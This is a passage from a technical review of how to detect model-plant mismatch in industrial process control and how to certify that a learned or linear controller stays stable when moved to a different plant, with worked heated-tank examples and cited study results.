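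Every model of a real plant is slightly wrong, so Badwe and colleagues ran a second simulation, of a heavy-oil distillation column, with a 50% error in one gain and 10% errors in all the other models. They could still distinguish the large error from the smaller ones.

They also analysed 2,000 data points from a kerosene hydrofiner, a unit that removes sulphur from kerosene, at Suncor Energy's oil sands plant in Alberta. The unit's MPC had three manipulated and seven controlled variables, and had performed badly since late 2006. Partial correlation flagged two of its models. A separate analysis refitted the models to the same data with Zhu's asymptotic method, found large errors in the same two, and concluded that the controller's model had gains with the wrong sign. The unit's operation had changed considerably in the two years since commissioning. The agreement between the analyses is encouraging,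 although two people worked on both.

Detecting mismatch this way requires a threshold for how large a correlation counts. Olivier and Craig advise against relying on the usual 99% confidence limits in industry, because the models that remove the other valves' influence are never perfect and leave small correlations behind. They suggest a fixed threshold, such as ±0.4. That threshold would have missed the correlation of 0.38 in the table, where the model had half the true gain.

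### Ignoring small errors on purpose

Knowing which few models to refit matters more as a controller gets larger. *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch from Routine Operation Data*, by Kano, Shigi and colleagues, summarises a survey of 305 MPC applications in Japan, which Forbes and colleagues also cite. Of these applications, 131 had ten or more controlled variables. When asked about general problems, 26% named low robustness against model error, the most common specific answer.

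When a model is wrong, the residual still depends on past inputs, and the detection method looks for this dependence. If the model for a valve is right, the valve's position 5 or 20 minutes ago should not help explain the current residual. The method uses stepwise regression to explain the residual, adding past inputs one at a time and keeping those that pass a statistical test. If it keeps many past positions of one valve, this suggests that the valve's model is wrong.

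With enough data, the test also selects inputs whose models are only slightly wrong. Kano and colleagues get round this by adding random noise to the recorded residual, offline, and repeating the selection with more and more noise. The traces of small errors drown first. The mismatch score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_k v_k\,(n_k-n_{k+1})$$

where $v_k$ is the variance of the added noise at level $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of inputs selected there. Each selected input adds to the score the highest noise variance that it survived.

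The method was tested on a simulated distillation column that separates a mixture into a top and a bottom product. A model predictive controller (MPC) adjusted the reflux (liquid returned to the top of the column) and the steam, while the feed varied as a disturbance. In one run, the model's gain was 50% too low from reflux to top product and 20% too low from feed to bottom product. In another, the model had the wrong delay from reflux to top product and the wrong time constant from steam to top product. The remaining models had gain errors of up to 5%.

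| | Reflux → top | Steam → top | Feed → top | Reflux → bottom | Steam → bottom | Feed → bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain errors: inputs selected without added noise | 26 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| Gain errors: score | 5.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Timing errors: inputs selected without added noise | 4 | 16 | 1 | 14 | 9 | 11 |
| Timing errors: score | 3.48 | 4.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

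The noise is needed to detect the timing errors. Without it, the model with the wrong delay from reflux to top product has only 4 selected inputs, fewer than three nearly correct models, which have between 9 and 14. With it, the two faulty models are clearly separated from the rest.

The method is still unreliable when inputs move together. On a simulated reactor, the deliberately altered model, from coolant flow to reactor temperature, scored highest at 23.2. The next highest score, 14.0, was for the effect of coolant temperature on liquid volume, which is zero in the linear model of the reactor. This was probably a false alarm, because coolant temperature and coolant flow had a correlation of up to 0.97 in the data. The method's main advantage is that it uses routine data, but both simulations included step changes in the set-points and disturbances, so neither shows how it performs on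 a plant running steadily.

### Raising an alarm

The methods so far analyse a stored batch of data. To watch a plant continuously, the engineer needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. A classic one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

The slack $k$ is the residual the engineer is willing to ignore. Any excess over $k$ accumulates in $g$, and the alarm sounds when $g$ reaches a threshold $h$. (A second sum with the signs reversed catches negative residuals.) Suppose the tank's thermometer reports once a minute, the slack is 0.5 °C and the threshold is 5 °C. A lasting residual of 6 °C triggers the alarm at once, and a lasting residual of 1 °C triggers it after 10 minutes. Doubling the threshold reduces false alarms but means the 1 °C residual takes 20 minutes to detect. The residual from the wrong delay peaks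 at 0.6 °C and fades without triggering an alarm. The cold inflow on plant A does trigger one, even though the model of plant A is perfect.

*Support Vector Machine Approach for Model-Plant Mismatch Detection*, by Lu, Forbes and colleagues, describes a detector for paper machines that is meant to distinguish a change in the plant from a change in the disturbances. It fits a plant model and a noise model to a two-hour window of operating data, then moves the window forward five minutes and refits them. A classifier called a one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the plant models from a period when the controller was working well. The alarm sounds when more than 95% of the plant models from the past two hours fall outside that boundary.

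In a 15-hour simulation with no set-point changes, Lu and colleagues changed the noise after 7 hours and doubled the plant's gain after 11. The detector for noise changes responded to the first change, and the detector for plant changes responded only to the second.

This relies on different information from Badwe and colleagues' remark, which it seems to contradict. The controller reacts to a measurement immediately, whereas the plant reacts to the valve only after a delay. A fit that accounts for this timing can sometimes separate the two responses, provided that disturbances keep the valve moving and the controller is complex enough. Lu and colleagues warn that the fit can fail if the controller is very simple or the delay is short. They warn that it can also fail if the plant gain is small, because uncertainty in the estimate then masks the mismatch. A neural network is not a simple controller,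 but close to a steady state a smooth network may behave much like a linear controller.

Because this alarm requires 23 of the 24 windows in two hours to be bad, it comes at least 1 hour and 50 minutes after the bad windows begin. On the original plant B, where the delay is doubled too, the growing swings would have driven the valve to its stops long before then. This kind of detector suits slow drift on a plant where the controller already works, but it doesn't protect the plant on a policy's first day.

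A lower alarm threshold would detect mismatch sooner but cause more false alarms. Each false alarm would trigger unnecessary identification experiments, and *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) notes that collecting sufficiently exciting data online may require pausing operation.

### Which mismatch matters for control

All these detectors look for mismatch that is unlikely to be due to chance, but an engineer wants to know whether the mismatch harms control. In Kano and colleagues' survey, 24% of the answers about gaps in theory were requests for a clearer relation between model accuracy and control performance. Badwe and colleagues note that their own method has this limitation, because even a very poor model can have little effect on the loop, depending on how the controller is designed.

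In *Effect of Model Plant Mismatch on MPC Performance and Mismatch Threshold Determination*, Tufa and Ka (2016) worked out how much mismatch is tolerable on the simulated distillation column that Kano and colleagues used. They accepted up to a 70% increase in total set-point tracking error. Of the four gains, one could then be from 20% too low to 40% too high, but another only from 13% too low to 7% too high, so a single threshold for the whole plant would be too strict for some models and too loose for others. The 5% gain errors that Kano and colleagues meant their noise to hide fall within all four ranges. These limits are for one MPC with one tuning, though.

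The tuning can decide whether a given mismatch matters at all. Botelho, Trierweiler and colleagues, in *Assessment of Model-Plant Mismatch by the Nominal Sensitivity Function for Unconstrained MPC*, weight the residual by how much of it the feedback leaves uncorrected:

$$y-y_0=(1-T_0)(y-\hat y)$$

Here $y_0$ is the output the loop would have produced if the model were perfect. The complementary sensitivity $T_0$ is the response of that ideal loop to its set-point. For slow changes, a controller with integral action brings the output to the set-point, so $T_0$ is 1 and the weight is zero. The heated tank's steady residual of 6 °C would therefore be ignored. For changes too fast for the controller to follow, $T_0$ is near zero and the residual gets full weight.

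Botelho and colleagues tested one MPC with a fast and a slow tuning on two simulated plants that differed from its model. The first plant had the same gain as the model but a different early response. Compared with a perfect model, this mismatch raised the variance of the control error by 12% with the fast tuning and lowered it by 6% with the slow one. The second plant had an early response close to the model's but a gain about a third higher. This mismatch lowered the variance by 4% with the fast tuning and by 14% with the slow one, so an engineer might reasonably leave the gain error uncorrected even though a mismatch detector would be right to flag it.

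An engineer could apply the idea to a learned policy by running the policy on a model of the plant and treating the result as $y_0$. A nonlinear policy has no single $T_0$, so the engineer would have to repeat the comparison for large and small changes and at different operating points.

Engineers can also judge the control directly, without a plant model. The index Harris proposed in 1989 compares the measured variance of the output with the lowest variance any feedback controller could achieve. No controller can cancel a disturbance before the loop's delay has passed, so this minimum depends on the delay and on the disturbances. An engineer who knows the delay can estimate the minimum from ordinary output records. If the minimum is 2 and the measured variance is 4, the index is 0.5, and better control could at most halve the variance. Using plant A's 1-minute delay for plant B, where the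 delay is longer, would make the estimated minimum too low and the controller look worse than it is.

The index needs no information about the controller, so it works for a neural network as well as for a PI loop. But according to Lu and colleagues, variance-based measures also react to changes in the disturbances alone. *Autocovariance-Based Plant-Model Mismatch Estimation for Linear MPC with Measurable Disturbances* (2016) adds that such benchmarks can neither locate mismatch nor measure its size. A good index also isn't evidence of a comfortable stability margin, since very tight control tends to use up that margin.

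### What a learned policy can be checked against

An MPC already contains the model needed to compute its residual, but a learned policy needs a separate source of predictions. This can be a companion plant model, a network that estimates future reward or safety, or a record of previously seen measurements.

The most direct way to detect mismatch is with a companion model, and the simulator that trained the policy can serve as one. Its residual on plant B shows how much plant B differs from the plant the policy learned on. An engineer also has reason to run a model fitted during plant B's own test, because its residual shows whether the plant has changed since then.

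In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested how well different detectors reveal faults while a policy lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault partway through the landings, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and changed dynamics. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random faulty moment higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector that compared each new state with the predictions of several neural networks had the highest average, 0.87. Two detectors of unfamiliar states averaged 0.73 and 0.65.

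The model-based detector worked much better when the dynamics had changed more. At the smallest change tested, its AUROC was 0.61, and a threshold that caught 95% of faulty moments would also have flagged 70% of clean ones. At the largest change, its AUROC was 0.93, and a threshold with the same detection rate would have flagged 17% of clean moments.

Delayed sensor readings were among the hardest faults to detect. The best of the eight detectors scored only 0.70, because each late reading looks plausible on its own. Delay is also hard to detect in the tank, where doubling it produces a residual of only 0.6 °C. An engineer should measure the delay before moving a policy to a plant whose thermometer is further down the pipe, because a monitor may well miss it.

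The alarm threshold matters as much as the signal. In the lander experiment, the model-based detector raised an alarm only above the highest score seen in clean validation data. It took an average of 272 steps to detect a fault, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began, with undetected faults counted as 334. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) later compared fifteen detectors, with the threshold set so that about 5% of clean moments would exceed it. The same kind of detector took 12.5 steps there. The tasks and faults differed, so the delays are only roughly comparable. However, on a plant with one measurement a minute, a 5% rate means about 72 false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore them.

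The later comparison covered six simulated tasks with ten policies each. The detector named in the paper's title combined a model that predicts the next state with one that infers the previous state. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.83 for a standard measure of distance from familiar states. The backward model was unnecessary, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward model alone. CUSUM did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.74 and an average delay of 183 steps, but it summed deviations in the raw measurements, not model residuals.

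These results are less relevant to a new plant than they seem. Of the four faults in the main comparison, three altered only the recorded sensor readings and the fourth jammed an actuator. The main results exclude changed dynamics because they could not be tested reliably in every task.

Checking whether measurements are familiar takes little computation and needs no plant model. On the lander, one such detector scored 0.997 for a sudden shift in the readings and 0.92 for the stuck engine. But this kind of check would miss a doubled gain if the tank's temperatures stayed within their usual range. A companion model can miss unfamiliar conditions. If the policy drives the tank to 15 °C above anything in its training, and the tank keeps responding as the model predicts, the residual stays small. Running both checks seems sensible, although in the six-task comparison, adding a familiarity score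 to the best detector did not improve it and delayed its alarms by about 5 steps.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning often comes with a second network that predicts future reward, and an engineer can monitor the residual, which is the difference between the predicted reward and the reward received. This residual has the excitation problem too. If the policy is rewarded for keeping the tank near the set-point, the prediction will be right whenever the tank stays there, regardless of the tank's gain.

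Predictions about safety allow a stricter test. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a learned function called a barrier. It is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and on average it should never rise while the controller runs. If that holds from a starting value of 0.1, the plant stays safe with a probability of at least 90%. The monitor starts a running product at 1 and, at each step, multiplies it by

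$$E=1+\lambda\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the latest change in the barrier and $\lambda$ sets the sensitivity. The alarm sounds when the product reaches $1/\alpha$. If the barrier is valid, the probability of a false alarm during the whole run is at most $\alpha$, however often the engineer looks.

Suppose the barrier starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.02 at every step, and $\lambda$ stays at 5, although Cao and colleagues adjust it as data arrive. Each factor is then 1.1. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the product has to reach 20, which takes 32 steps, and by then the barrier is at 0.74. With a limit of 1%, the product has to reach 100, which takes 49 steps. By then the barrier is at 1.08, and the plant may already have left the safe region.

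Cao and colleagues say an alarm means that the data no longer support the barrier, not that danger is close. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because while the tank sits at its set-point the barrier doesn't change, so every factor is 1 and no evidence builds up in either direction.

Researchers have also looked for warnings inside the policy itself, mostly in robots that act on camera images and written instructions. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tested whether a network's internal activity could predict failures when something blocked the camera's view, and found an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, depending on the layer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports earlier and more reliable intervention from combining two checks, one for inconsistent actions over time and one for lack of progress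 on the task. A policy can be consistent and still wrong, as the PI controller was on plant B. A column that runs at steady state for months has no task to finish, so the progress check would need a substitute.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) averages detection time only over the failures that the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses most failures can still have a short average.

These monitors all have to learn what normal operation looks like. Mittag and colleagues used 70 fault-free runs of each policy to fit and calibrate their detectors. No such runs exist for plant B until the policy has controlled it, so the first monitor has to come from plant A or from simulation. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares an unchanged monitor with one that keeps learning from outcomes after a robot's task or policy changes. The unchanged monitor caught between 39% and 92% of failures, depending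 on the set of tasks and the time since the change. The updated monitor caught between 79% and 97%, but it needs failures to learn from, and those cost far more on a distillation column than on a simulated robot. The unchanged monitor's false-alarm rate stayed close to its 10% target throughout, so checking that rate alone would not have revealed the missed failures.

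## From a bound on mismatch to a claim of stability

A plant test bounds how far plant B departs from a model, and the residuals can show when that bound no longer holds. An engineer still has to work out whether a controller from plant A will be stable on plant B. Control theorists have had good ways to do this for linear controllers for decades. The guarantees available for neural networks cover less and take far more computation.

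### The small-gain test

Let $P$ be plant A's response to its valve and $K$ the controller's response to the error. Plant B's response is then $P(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the relative difference between the plants. If plant B has twice the gain and is otherwise the same, $\Delta=1$. With a little algebra,

$$1+KP(1+\Delta)=(1+KP)(1+T\Delta),\qquad T=\frac{KP}{1+KP}$$

Imagine plant A changing gradually into plant B. The loop can become unstable only by passing through a point where the left side is zero at some frequency. The factor $1+KP$ is never zero, because the controller is stable on plant A. The factor $1+T\Delta$ can't reach zero either if

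$$|T(\omega)|\,|\Delta(\omega)|<1\quad\text{at every frequency }\omega$$

This is the small-gain test for relative mismatch. $T$ is the complementary sensitivity, the response of the loop on plant A to its set-point. The engineer needs only a bound on the size of $\Delta$ at each frequency, such as the three-sigma bound from a plant test.

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, proves a version of this test that allows the gain, dynamics and delay to all be wrong at once. The proof assumes that both plants are stable without control, as the heated tank is.

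### Working the test on the heated tank

On plant A, controller and plant together give $KP=0.5\,e^{-s}/s$. Setting $s=j\omega$, with $\omega$ in radians per minute, gives

$$|T(\omega)|=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25+\omega^2-\omega\sin\omega}}$$

The term $\omega^2-\omega\sin\omega$ is zero at $\omega=0$ and positive everywhere else, so $|T|$ has its maximum of 1 at zero frequency.

Suppose plant B differs only in its gain, by a factor $k$. Then $\Delta=k-1$ at every frequency, and the test requires $|k-1|<1$, so it certifies any $k$ between 0 and 2. The true upper limit is 3.14, which Skogestad and Grimholt calculated.

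Suppose the new plant differs only by an extra $\theta$ minutes of delay. Then $\Delta=e^{-j\omega\theta}-1$, and its size is $2|\sin(\omega\theta/2)|$, which is never more than $\omega\theta$. The loop is therefore stable if $\theta\,\omega|T|<1$ at every frequency. The product $\omega|T|$ peaks at 0.795, near $\omega=1.14$, so this condition guarantees stability for up to $1/0.795=1.26$ minutes of extra delay. Using the exact size of $\Delta$ raises this to 1.38 minutes. The loop actually stays stable until the total delay reaches 3.14 minutes, 2.14 minutes more than plant A's.

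The test is cautious because it uses the size of the error and ignores its direction. Doubling the gain makes $\Delta=1$, and reducing it to zero makes $\Delta=-1$. With zero gain, the tank doesn't respond to its valve and can't be controlled, so the test has to reject $\Delta=-1$. It therefore also has to reject $\Delta=1$, which is the same size.

For the original plant B, with twice the gain and twice the delay, $\Delta=2e^{-j\omega}-1$ and $|\Delta|=\sqrt{5-4\cos\omega}$. At $\omega=0.9$, $|\Delta|$ is 1.59 and $|T|$ is 0.84. Their product is 1.33, so plant B fails the test, and the loop is in fact unstable. But failing the test doesn't prove instability, since a plant with 2.5 times the gain and the original delay also fails and is stable.

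The formula also shows at which frequencies the model must be accurate. At 2 radians per minute, $|T|$ has fallen to 0.32, so the test allows a relative error of about 310%. An engineer with limited testing time should use it on the lower frequencies, where the controller is active.

### Measuring the distance between two plants

The relative error is an awkward measure when a plant's response is close to zero, or when one plant is stable without control and the other isn't. The ν-gap, which Glenn Vinnicombe introduced in 1993, avoids both problems. At each frequency, it compares the two responses using

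$$\psi(\omega)=\frac{|P_1-P_2|}{\sqrt{1+|P_1|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|P_2|^2}}$$

Geometrically, each response becomes a point on a sphere of diameter 1, and $\psi$ is the straight-line distance between the two points. Very large responses all lie close together near the top of the sphere. The ν-gap is the largest value of $\psi$ over all frequencies if the two plants satisfy a condition that accounts for unstable behaviour. Otherwise it is 1, its maximum.

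The generalised stability margin $b$ measures a controller on the same scale. For one valve and one measurement, Wafi's general formula reduces to

$$b=\min_\omega\frac{|1+PK|}{\sqrt{1+|P|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|K|^2}}$$

This is the smallest distance on the sphere between the plant's response and $-1/K$, the response that would put the loop on the edge of instability. If plant B is closer to plant A than the edge is, the same controller stabilises plant B. That is the ν-gap theorem: a controller with margin $b_1$ on the first plant also stabilises the second if the gap $\delta$ between them is smaller than $b_1$. Its margin on the second plant is then at least $b_2$, where

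$$\arcsin b_2=\arcsin b_1-\arcsin\delta$$

With temperature in °C and the valve in per cent, the PI controller has a margin of 0.23 on plant A. Doubling the plant's gain produces a gap of 0.33, so the theorem doesn't apply. But this result depends on the units. If the engineer counts the valve opening in steps of 2.5%, the plant gain becomes 5 °C per step and the controller gain becomes 1 step per °C. The gap is still 0.33, but the margin rises to 0.40, so the theorem now guarantees stability. The engineer can choose the most favourable units because changing them doesn't alter the physical loop.

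The table compares the two tests on four versions of the tank, using steps of 2.5%.

| Change from plant A | Peak of $\lvert T\Delta\rvert$ (must be below 1) | ν-gap (must be below 0.40) | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and delay both × 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | stable |
| Gain × 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | stable |
| Delay × 2 | 0.75 | 0.41 | stable |
| Gain and delay both × 2 (plant B) | 1.33 | 0.57 | unstable |

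Each test certifies one change that the other narrowly fails to certify, so both are worth running. For the doubled gain, the arcsine formula guarantees a remaining margin of at least 0.075, and the actual margin is 0.18.

### Alike in open loop, different under feedback

Georgiou and Smith (2008), in *Feedback Control and the Arrow of Time*, describe two systems as close in the usual sense when one controller can stabilise both and give similar closed-loop responses. This closeness depends little on how similarly the plants behave without a controller.

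Take three simple plants, with time in seconds:

$$P_1=\frac{100}{s+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{100}{s-1},\qquad P_3=\frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}$$

After a step input, the output of $P_1$ levels off, while the output of $P_2$ grows without limit. $P_3$ looks almost the same as $P_1$ but has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, which an engineer could easily miss on a trend chart.

With a controller that subtracts the output from the set-point, $P_1$ becomes $100/(s+101)$ and $P_2$ becomes $100/(s+99)$, so both settle within a fraction of a second and are hard to tell apart. Without control, $P_1$ settles and $P_2$ runs away, but both do so slowly enough for a strong, fast controller to override. The same controller is unstable with $P_3$ because it reacts so quickly that the plant's two small lags make its corrections arrive too late. The ν-gap is 0.02 between $P_1$ and $P_2$ and 0.89 between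 $P_1$ and $P_3$, while the controller's margin on $P_1$ is 0.71.

Comparing start-up curves or step tests can therefore make the transfer look safer or riskier than it is. The difference that matters is near the frequencies where the controller can no longer keep up, and a slow trend chart barely shows it.

In *Prototypical Description and Controller Design for a Set of Systems*, Munser, Hempel and colleagues (2020) used this idea to sort 80 simulated linear plants into five groups, with one controller for each group. They designed each controller for an artificial plant constructed near the centre of its group. In the first group, the largest gap to the central plant was 0.31, below the controller's margin of 0.40, so the theorem covered every member. The five controllers stabilised all 80 plants, including some in the same group whose open-loop responses looked quite different. Plants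 far from their group's centre still behaved differently under control, so stability didn't guarantee equal performance.

Munser and colleagues state the theorem with "if and only if", which is too strong for a single pair of plants. The tank with doubled gain is a counterexample when its valve is measured in per cent, because its gap exceeds the margin yet the loop is stable. A gap above the margin means the controller fails on some plant at that distance, but not necessarily on plant B.

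### When plant B is uncertain

An owner may have to decide before testing plant B, knowing only roughly how such plants vary. Renganathan (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric*, treats the second plant's parameters as random, which makes the gap random too. (The gap metric is an older relative of the ν-gap with a similar theorem.) If the average gap is below the margin, then

$$\text{probability of stability}\ \ge\ 1-\exp\left(-\frac{(b-\text{average gap})^2}{2\sigma^2L^2}\right)$$

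Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the parameters and $L$ limits how quickly the gap can grow as they change.

Renganathan's example is a one-state plant with a margin of 0.7071. Across 10,000 sampled variations, the gap averaged 0.3032 and was below the margin 97.8% of the time. The formula guaranteed at least a 55.6% probability of stability. A direct calculation, possible for a loop this simple, shows that the controller stabilises more than 99.9% of the variations. Each step towards a general guarantee lowered the figure, and 55.6% would be useless to someone approving a move.

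The probability also depends on the assumed population of plants. Renganathan assumes normally distributed parameters, but a real set of plants may include one with the wrong valve fitted. The theorem covers only linear plants and controllers.

### Choosing which plant to learn from

A company with several trained policies could use the same distance to decide which one to move. Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig (2020) tried this on quadrotors in *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots*. They wanted a 36-gram quadrotor to follow hand-drawn paths more accurately, using experience from one of five others. Two of the five were simulators, and some were much larger and heavier than the target.

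The method needs no equations for either quadrotor. Each one flies back and forth in a smooth wave under its existing controller, and the software compares how far the two move and how much they lag. This gives $\psi$ at one frequency. An optimiser then picks the next frequency to find the largest difference. The estimates had settled after nine rounds.

Each source quadrotor had a neural network, trained on 2,100 data points, that adjusted the set-point sent to the existing controller so the aircraft would follow the intended path. Sorocky and colleagues gave the target quadrotor each network in turn, along with a small online correction fitted to its latest 50 data points, and flew 15 paths.

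| Source | Distance from target | Average tracking error (m) | Reduction compared with no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same model, 31 g) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 67.2% |
| 2 (simulator of that model) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 66.2% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 57.9% |
| 4 (simulator) | 0.48 | 0.14 | 52.1% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 12.3% |

The ranking by distance matched the ranking by tracking error, and the best source gave 62% better performance than the worst. In some flights, tracking was worse with the network from source 5 than with no network. But sources 4 and 5 were almost equally distant, and their errors differed by nearly a factor of two, so distance was a poor guide to the size of the benefit.

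An accompanying simulation shows why comparing parameters isn't enough. It used simple two-state robot models that differed in two parameters, one of which was how strongly the robot responded to commands. Of the three sources, the one closest to the target on that parameter was the least similar to it.

Sorocky and colleagues note that they have no distance threshold below which transfer is guaranteed to help. The distance only ranks the candidates, so even the best-ranked one may transfer badly. The networks also adjusted set-points for a controller that already flew the aircraft, a task that tolerates more error than moving the valves directly.

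### Why a network can't take the controller's place in the formula

Calculating the margin $b$ requires a value of $K$ at each frequency. A linear controller has one, because doubling the error doubles its response. A neural network may respond disproportionately more to a large error than to a small one, so no single $K$ describes it. Wafi states that an engineer can't evaluate the margin by substituting the network for $K$, but may evaluate it for a justified linearisation of the network around an equilibrium.

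To linearise the loop, the engineer replaces the network with its slope at the set-point. Suppose a policy acts like the tank's PI controller for small errors but responds four times as strongly to errors above 3 °C. Near the set-point, loop gain times delay is 0.5 on plant A, and the linearised loop is comfortably stable. For large errors the product approaches 2, above the limit of 1.57. A large enough disturbance could then start swings that never die out, and the engineer could not detect this risk from the margin at the set-point.

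Wafi's simulations show how far apart the linear figures and a policy's behaviour can be. The policy learned to control a plant with a time constant of 156 seconds and no delay, and then ran on the same plant with various delays and a sticking valve. On its own, it worked well with delays up to about 20 seconds and got worse beyond that. The ν-gap from the delay-free plant was 0.42 for a delay of 25 seconds, 0.63 for 50 seconds and 0.81 for 100 seconds. The study also reports a benchmark robustness figure of 0.79, which Wafi declines to treat as the policy's margin. Anyone who did would have approved a 50-second delay. (Poor tracking doesn't prove instability, so this isn't a strict counterexample.)

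A Smith predictor can reduce the problem by handling the delay outside the policy. It runs a plant model alongside the controller and feeds back an estimate of what the measurement would be without the delay. The engineer can then correct the delay setting for plant B without changing the policy's weights. On the tank with its PI controller, adding a predictor raises the delay error that the simpler bound certifies from 1.26 to 2 minutes. In Wafi's simulations with the predictor, the same policy tracked about equally well across the delays shown, even on an unstable plant that the small-gain theorem doesn't cover.

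### Bounding the policy's slope

Some guarantees apply to the network itself. The simplest uses the policy's Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, the most its output can change per unit change in input. Wafi combines this constant with the Razumikhin method for systems with delay. The method checks that a measure of how far the plant is from its target falls whenever that measure is close to its highest value over the past delay period.

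Wafi's condition is a matrix inequality, but for the tank it simplifies. If $k$ is the plant gain, the inequality has a solution exactly when

$$k\,L_\pi<1$$

The condition does not depend on the delay or the time constant, so the guarantee holds for any constant delay. A policy that never moves the valve by more than 0.2% per °C would be stable on both plant A, where the product is 0.4, and plant B, where it is 0.8. The engineer needs only two numbers to check this guarantee for a moved neural policy.

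The condition allows only weak control. On plant A, the policy must move the valve by less than 0.5% per °C, while the PI controller's gain is 2.5. Such a policy removes less than half of a lasting disturbance, so a cold inflow that would cool the tank by 2 °C still leaves it more than 1 °C too cold. Integral action would fix this, but the condition excludes it because everything outside the policy must settle without control, and an integrator doesn't. Wafi also points out that training doesn't enforce the condition, so the engineer has to check it afterwards.

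### Bounding each part of the network

Integral quadratic constraints describe the loop in more detail. The engineer replaces each difficult part of the loop with an inequality linking its input and output. One inequality can express the fact that the output of a common type of artificial neuron always lies between zero and the input. Another can limit how far the plant may differ from its model. A solver then looks for one quadratic function that decreases for every system satisfying all the inequalities.

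*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how to apply this to neural controllers with internal memory on plants that are only partly measured. Training can keep the controller among those that have a certificate, so the guarantee holds for the finished policy. This suits a move to plant B well because the problem includes the allowed difference between the plants from the start.

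However, the certificate has to hold for every network and plant that satisfies the inequalities, not just the pair in use, so a stable policy can fail to get one. The certificate can also be hard to compute. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes the underlying method, semidefinite programming, as numerically sensitive and infeasible for systems with many states.

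*React to Surprises* (2025) builds stability into the structure of the policy instead. Every setting of the weights gives a robustly stable loop, whatever the reward or training data. This is useful when a policy will keep training on plant B, because the updates can't take it outside the stable family. The guarantee holds only if plant B is among the plants the designer allowed for.

### Lyapunov certificates

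A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a number to every state of the plant. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step while the controller runs, the plant must approach the target, much as a ball that always rolls downhill ends up at the bottom of a bowl. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the condition as

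$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)<V(x)$$

where $x$ is the current state, $\pi$ the policy and $f$ the plant model that gives the next state. Testing a million states isn't a proof, because the condition might fail between them. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN instead computes a guaranteed bound for a whole box of states. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the box and tries again, handling tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

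The condition contains $f$, so a certificate obtained with plant A's model doesn't carry over to plant B. The engineer has to put in plant B's model and run the check again.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shows roughly how large a system current methods can handle. The software trains a neural network to serve as $V$, divides the states into regions where the network is affine, and checks each region separately. Wherever the check fails, it adds the failing state to the training data and repeats the process.

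| System | States | Neural controller | Time to find and prove a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | yes, 2 layers of 6 neurons | 11 seconds |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | yes, 4 layers of 64 neurons | 53 minutes |
| Epidemic model | 10 | no | 77 seconds |

The certificate for the robot arm covers joint angles up to 22.5 degrees from the target position. Three competing methods either ran out of time on the arm after an hour or failed to produce a usable certificate. Finding $V$ took most of the 53 minutes, since checking a finished $V$ took 143 seconds. An engineer with a certificate for plant A could therefore check the same $V$ on plant B's model before searching for a new one. If that check fails, a different $V$ may still work.

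Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Other recent certificates are also for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for a levitated iron ball with three states, and *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

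Delays make process plants harder than their size suggests. A model in this form has to store every valve movement whose effect hasn't yet reached the thermometer. If the controller acts every 10 seconds, plant B's 2-minute delay adds 12 stored values to the temperature and the integral term. One tank with one valve then has 14 states, compared with four for the robot arm.

A certificate can cover a range of plants, but it may then hold for fewer starting states. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) certifies a neural pendulum controller for every plant gain between 0.75 and 1.25 times the nominal value. The certified set of starting angles and speeds was 7.6 times as large as that from a method based on matrix inequalities, and grew by 17% after further training of the certificate. It was still smaller than the set certified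 in a related test without this uncertainty. The small-gain test can almost certify the tank's PI controller for a plant with twice the nominal gain, which is far outside the pendulum controller's range.

All these proofs are about the model $f$. The Lyapunov benchmark in the 2026 neural network verification contest concerned a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the benchmark's organisers had replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilises the approximation. Extending the proof to the quadrotor would require a bound on the difference between the two, and a reason to believe that the decrease in $V$ is large enough to offset that difference.

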